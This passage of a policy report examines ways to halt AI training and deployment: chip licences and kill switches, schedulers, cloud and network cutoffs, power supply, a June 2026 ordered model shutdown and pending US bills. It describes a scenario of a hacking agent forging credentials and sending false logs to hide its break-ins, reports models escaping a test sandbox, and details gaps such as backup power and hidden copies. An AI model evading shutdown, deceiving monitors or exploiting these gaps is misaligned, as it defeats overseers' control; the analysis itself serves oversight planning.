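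Chips could also stop when they should not. A cyberattack on the licensing service, a long network failure or the loss of the signing keys would eventually halt every chip that depended on them. A faulty security block could halt an individual chip. Petrie recommends backups of the keys in several countries, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage. These precautions are sensible for short failures, but the chips would be permanently unusable if every copy of the keys were destroyed.

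### The dispute over kill switches

In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security problems with the company's chips. In a statement reproduced in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

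Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that they never should. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, called kill switches a gift to hackers because a hidden control creates a single point of failure. His main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made users less confident that their systems were secure. Reber also warned that such controls would damage trust in American technology, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

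This is a convincing argument against a secret command that can reach any chip in the world. It applies less well to a usage licence that the buyer knows about from the start, with a published design and no way for outsiders to send the chip a command. Reber objected to controls that disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent. The argument about a single point of failure still applies, because a licensing authority is one unless several independent parties share its keys. Reber also pointed out that GPUs run in MRI machines and air-traffic systems. Most proposals would avoid such equipment by covering only high-end data-centre chips, although hospitals and airports may rent those too.

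The Chinese suspicions were plausible, though no public evidence has confirmed them. Within days of Nvidia's denial, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, confirmed that the United States was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better (Taipei Times, 2025). Buyers elsewhere are uneasy too. In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column in India's *Business Standard*, Sharma (2026) warns that remote controls in chips threaten national sovereignty. Sharma goes too far in suggesting that the ability to read a chip's condition is itself a way to shut it down. Sharma later explains that somebody has to build in a switch deliberately, and that no major chipmaker is widely known to have admitted responding to an export violation by disabling chips it had sold.

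Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to keep it out of this dispute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. Nvidia has changed its position on tracking chips but apparently not on disabling them. As described in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the safeguards it announced in November 2026 include no way to switch chips off.

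Petrie suggests that, in return for licensing, governments might allow exports of advanced chips to foreign customers who cannot buy them at all today. O'Gara and colleagues think such controls could make wider export bans less necessary. A buyer with no other source of advanced chips might accept these terms, but China is less likely to because its own manufacturers already supply almost half of its market.

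### Foster's plan for operating licences

Bill Foster, the congressman behind the plan for location checks, has always wanted to combine them with licences. Reuters reported that his original plan would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act as introduced required only location tracking and left licensing for further study.

Foster explained the full plan in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). Each time a chip started up, it would compare the date on its licence with a timer that the owner could not change, and it would not start if the licence had expired. Owners might renew the licence every six months. Foster said Nvidia's GPU modules already contained a suitable timer. The plan would also require secure boot to be compulsory, and Foster was unsure from Nvidia's public documents whether it always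 was.

A chip that checked its licence only at start-up could keep running after the licence expired, as long as it stayed on. Petrie's countdown does not have this gap. The gap may not matter much for smuggled chips, which have to be switched off for transport, but it would matter a great deal in an attempt to stop a training run in progress.

Foster also sees renewal as a way to enforce other rules. If an AI company stopped reporting what it did with its chips, the government could raise this when the company's licences came up for renewal. Foster doubts that other democracies would let a US president alone decide who may run advanced chips, and suggests giving keys to six countries that control important parts of the supply chain. Any four of them could issue a licence. This might reassure buyers in Europe or Japan, but it would not reassure buyers in China, which Foster names as one of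 the countries the scheme is meant to keep out.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster plans a bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

Even if Congress passed such a law quickly, most of its effect would be delayed because, as with flexHEG, new chips would take years to design and years more to replace the old ones. Firmware could shorten the wait, since it might also cover chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty and of easier approval for future purchases, then using attestation to confirm that it is installed. Legitimate companies would probably comply. Smugglers who already have chips would be the least likely to install the update because they have no warranty to lose, and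 their older chips are the ones that most need a lock.

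## Stopping work through the operator, the cloud or the power supply

Chips with built-in locks are years away. For now, anyone who wants to stop AI work has to go through the people who run the chips, rent them out, connect them to the internet or supply their electricity. The table lists five places to do this, from the most selective to the bluntest:

| Place | Who can act | Speed | What else stops | What someone must know first |
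| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job scheduler | The operator | Seconds to minutes | Nothing | Which job it is |
| Model-serving system | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Every product that relies on the model | Which model it is, and everywhere it runs |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's other work with that provider | Which customer is behind the work |
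| Site network | The site's operator, or all of its internet carriers | Minutes for the operator, longer for the carriers | Every online service at the site | The site and all its connections |
| Electricity | The site's operator, or the utility | Seconds from inside the building; perhaps days from outside if there is backup power | Everything at the site | The site and all its power sources |

The speeds are rough estimates and leave out the time it takes to reach a decision, which may well be longer.

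A job scheduler assigns work to a data centre's machines. It lists each job with its owner and its chips, so the operator can end one training run without stopping the others. Ending a job also closes its channels to the GPU, and in Bakita and Anderson's experiment none of a program's work completed while its channels were disabled. Freezing the program on the host may not be enough, because in a system like Blink the GPU keeps launching work by itself. But the scheduler belongs to the operator, who could restart the same job under another name.

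A cloud provider can suspend an account without the customer's help, and Ansari counts this among the measures that are ready now. Suspension stops everything the customer runs with that provider, including work unrelated to the problem, but does not affect what the customer runs elsewhere. It is no use where the developer owns the data centre.

Cutting a site's network connection is a better way to stop a deployed model than a training run. It prevents the site from serving users, but a training run contained within the site can continue if its data is already there.

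### A real shutdown in June 2026

The model-serving system sends each request to a machine that has the model loaded. The one good example of a government stopping AI models at this point is from 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The models were offline by 10:29 pm, when the Associated Press reported the story in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The stop took about five hours at most, including the time Anthropic needed to decide how to comply.

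The order covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

The restrictions were also reversible. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. The Commerce Department then lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic planned to start restoring general access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

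Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The case therefore shows how quickly a developer that complies can act, but it shows little about what would happen if a developer refused or an AI system interfered.

Stopping the model may also not stop everything it has started, because AI agents can leave instructions waiting on other systems or pass tasks to other programs. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, withdraws its permission halfway through, and then checks independently whether the waiting changes stopped and the agent's credentials no longer work.

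Few organisations seem ready for such a drill. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells security software and so has an interest in finding a gap.

### What a pause does to the work

Developers regularly save the state of a training run because chips fail. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves its state every 30 minutes. If the power goes off just before a save, the developer loses

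10,000 chips × 0.5 hours = 5,000 chip-hours.

A run of 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours. Stopping it without warning would lose about 0.02% of that in the worst case, and half as much on average if the stop came at a random moment. With a few minutes' warning, the developer can save first and lose almost nothing. The chips' idle time is a much larger loss, at 240,000 chip-hours for each day of the pause.

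A regulator can therefore order a short pause in training without destroying much work, even if the alarm turns out to be false. But the developer can also use the saved state to resume training elsewhere, so someone has to monitor the saved copies as well as the chips. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights and the optimiser's records might take up about 1 TB, which a 100 Gbit/s link could carry to another site in 80 seconds.

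Other kinds of work lose different things:

| Work | What an abrupt stop loses | How it resumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Updates since the last save | From the saved state |
| Reinforcement learning | The same, plus half-written answers | From the saved state, writing those answers again |
| Generating synthetic data | Text that the chips had not yet stored | With the next prompt |
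| Evaluation | Tests in progress | By repeating them |
| Answering customers | Answers in progress | At another site, or when the customer tries again |
| Agents working for customers | Possibly the agent's record of what it has done | After someone checks which steps it completed |

Inference is easy to move because each request is more or less independent of the others. If a service runs at ten equal sites, each at 80% of capacity, and one site stops, the other nine can take over its users and run at 89%. If two stop, the remaining eight are full. The service has to turn people away only if a third site stops. A regulator who closed one site to stop a model would probably only slow its answers.

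Stopping a model everywhere has the opposite problem, since many businesses now rely on one for their daily work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that these workflows could break down overnight. Darren Guccione, who heads another security company, expects smaller firms to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both advise companies to prepare alternatives. A regulator might also hesitate to order a model stopped if hospitals or utilities had no alternative.

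### Can the authorities cut the power?

Cutting the power is the best-known proposal for stopping an AI system that nobody can control. The Brown University study *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law.

The study is about places where models run for users, not where developers train them. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so these places are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

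1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem.
2. They or a cloud provider disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel internet carriers and others to disconnect it.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. It is needed only if the earlier steps fail, for example because the developer is unwilling to act or because people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might cause these failures itself by deceiving the people who would otherwise stop it.

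They base their case on a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

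Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to shut the system down if the companies in such a case don't act voluntarily. They call cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. They identify five problems that could undermine an order today, including the difficulty of locating the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

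Even if Congress settled the legal questions, data centres would still have backup power. Their batteries and generators are designed to keep them running through an outage, whether the cause is an accident or a government order. Some developers are also adding generators as a main source of power. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58% of data centres' power demand would have to come from alternative sources if they kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid.

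The reliable place to cut the power is inside the building, between the backup supply and the machines. A breaker there works whether the machines are running on grid or backup power, and in a shared data centre it can cut off one customer without affecting the others. But only the operator, or someone the operator lets in, can reach it. The utility can cut off grid power without the operator's consent, but the backup generators can then keep the machines running.

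### Schemes that reduce demand on request

Grid operators already ask data centres to use less power during shortages. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that AI data centres can even help relieve a strained grid if their owners build and run them for this purpose. The power supply to a large site can be adjusted, but the existing schemes are meant to relieve the grid, not to stop computation.

One of the strictest rules is Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. In a grid emergency, the grid operator can have them reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators. They must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it has to impose outages. Switching to generators eases a shortage, but every chip in the building keeps working.

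Similarly, an emergency order from the US Department of Energy in May 2026 allowed PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., to call on large users with backup generation as a last resort before rolling blackouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

PJM then proposed an interim scheme under which new sites of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring their own supply would lose power before other customers in a shortage. A registry would record the location and demand of every site of that size, and PJM would share it with the states. However, PJM told Reuters that it had no authority to cut off individual sites itself and would have to rely on utilities and state governments.

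The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of the plan on 9 October, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The commission said that the rules for cutting off large users intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The dispute was about ordinary power shortages, and there were months to prepare, so the doubts Colgan and colleagues raise about a sudden emergency seem well founded.

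Such a registry would help find the largest sites but miss many that matter. A B200 uses up to 1.2 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts is enough for about 42,000 of them, before counting cooling and other equipment. A site with 10,000 B200s would be well below the limit. At 40% utilisation, and counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, it could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days.

### Proposals in Congress

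Most of the bills that American lawmakers introduced in 2026 would act on the developer and the model-serving system, and leave the power supply alone. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to

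- stop the model's inference,
- end or suspend users' access, and
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents would include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend would also count, even before it caused any damage.

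The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would check this through audits, telemetry or inspections. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is a lot for a company just above the revenue limit, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under four hours.

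The bill also directs the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, reducing its share of the chips or returning customers to an earlier version. These would reduce the disruption to businesses that depend on the model. Reducing a model's share of the chips is the closest the bill comes to using compute as a chokepoint.

Lieu's draft bill has an odd gap, because its definition of an incident leaves out anything that happens in structured testing. The Next Web reports that, in the same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a research sandbox during an internal cybersecurity test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the incident as OpenAI's agents hacking another company, Hugging Face. The bill might not cover this incident, though a court could perhaps decide that the exemption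 ended when the models left the sandbox. The draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, which may explain the wording.

The simpler AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Republican John Kennedy, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without the usual procedure, a request that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because such a broad rule might affect search engines and medical software. Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks, as a further delay.

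The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the bill most relevant to training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

| Bill | Who decides to stop | Where the stop happens | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Model-serving system and user accounts | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
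| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The model or its serving system | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on 16 September; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
| Frontier Act | The Commerce Secretary | The company's development work | Introduced in the House in July |

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may soon have to start again.

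Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires a technical capability to stop a system and a check that it was used. But the criticism is fair when the developer has lost control of the model, because the bill provides no backup way to stop it through the data centre or the utility.

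The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself would be dangerous. Nvidia objected to remote controls in chips on similar grounds, since anyone who captured such a control could use it. This objection is stronger against new controls in hardware than against a switch at the developer, because Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a developer can already take its models offline. Legally requiring such a switch would add little for an attacker to exploit, unless the government also got direct access to it.

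### A training run at a known site

How much these methods help depends on the situation. The easiest case is a lab training a model on 10,000 chips in a single known building. The operator can save the run and end it through the scheduler within minutes, without stopping other jobs. If the operator refuses, a court can order someone to switch off the machines. The delay may be harmful, but the building will still be there when the order is issued.

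An outsider can also confirm a complete stop fairly easily. In the measurements from earlier sections, an A100 drew about 370 watts in training and between 63 and 96 watts when idle. If all the chips stopped, their power use would fall by roughly three quarters or more, and even a meter for the whole site should show this. The meter would be much less useful if the site were allowed to keep serving customers, since the operator might use the freed chips for more inference. The verifier would then need one of the methods for telling training from inference.

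The legal means of stopping a training run are less developed than the technical ones. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not apply to a model still in training, because nobody outside the company uses it yet and it earns no revenue. The Frontier Act would apply, but only if a catastrophe were imminent. No court could order a rival state to stop a run. A verifier could establish that the other side had not stopped, but would then have to rely on whatever penalties the agreement provided.

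### A deployed model at many sites

The developer of a model that runs at dozens of sites can withdraw it everywhere with one decision, as Anthropic did within hours. Stopping it would be very hard for anyone else, who would have to close nearly all the sites at once to keep users' requests from moving to the ones that remained. Cutting the power to all the sites would work only if their backup generators did not start, and it would also stop every other service in those buildings.

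This advantage disappears if the developer has handed over the weights. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the hacking agent runs on a licensed copy that the developer can't switch off. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much either. The mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn less than $500 million from it, so the bill would not let the Secretary give the firm an order. The original developer might well be large enough, but it has no control over the agent. The best party to approach is then the data centre's operator, provided someone has identified the data centre.

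A regulator could prepare for a shutdown by requiring companies that license powerful models to keep a list of where each copy runs and whom to call at each site. The companies would have to keep the list current, since a service can move to new machines within minutes.

### A model on unknown machines

None of the five places helps against a copy on a machine that nobody has found. The 140 GB model from the earlier examples needs only two H100s, which together draw about 1.4 kilowatts, less than many electric heaters. A utility would not notice that load, and a cloud provider would see one small customer among thousands. Finding the chips depends on registries, customer records and intelligence. A usage licence would stop the chips only if they had the necessary lock.

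An agent is also harder to stop if it has many copies. If there were 100 and the authorities found 95, the remaining five could still do harm and perhaps make more copies. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They restrict their study to agents that can't do this.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly said in November 2026 that emergency shutdowns at several layers could help with some problems, but that an AI system may also run on computers outside American jurisdiction (NDTV, *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*).

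The remaining options are extreme. Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explored three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The first two would do great damage to people who had nothing to do with the problem, and shutting down the internet would not stop a machine that was already running the model.

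It is far easier to keep the weights from leaving in the first place. Even in their worst case, the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would make stealing this model take hours instead of seconds. That might give someone time to notice the theft and cut the connection.
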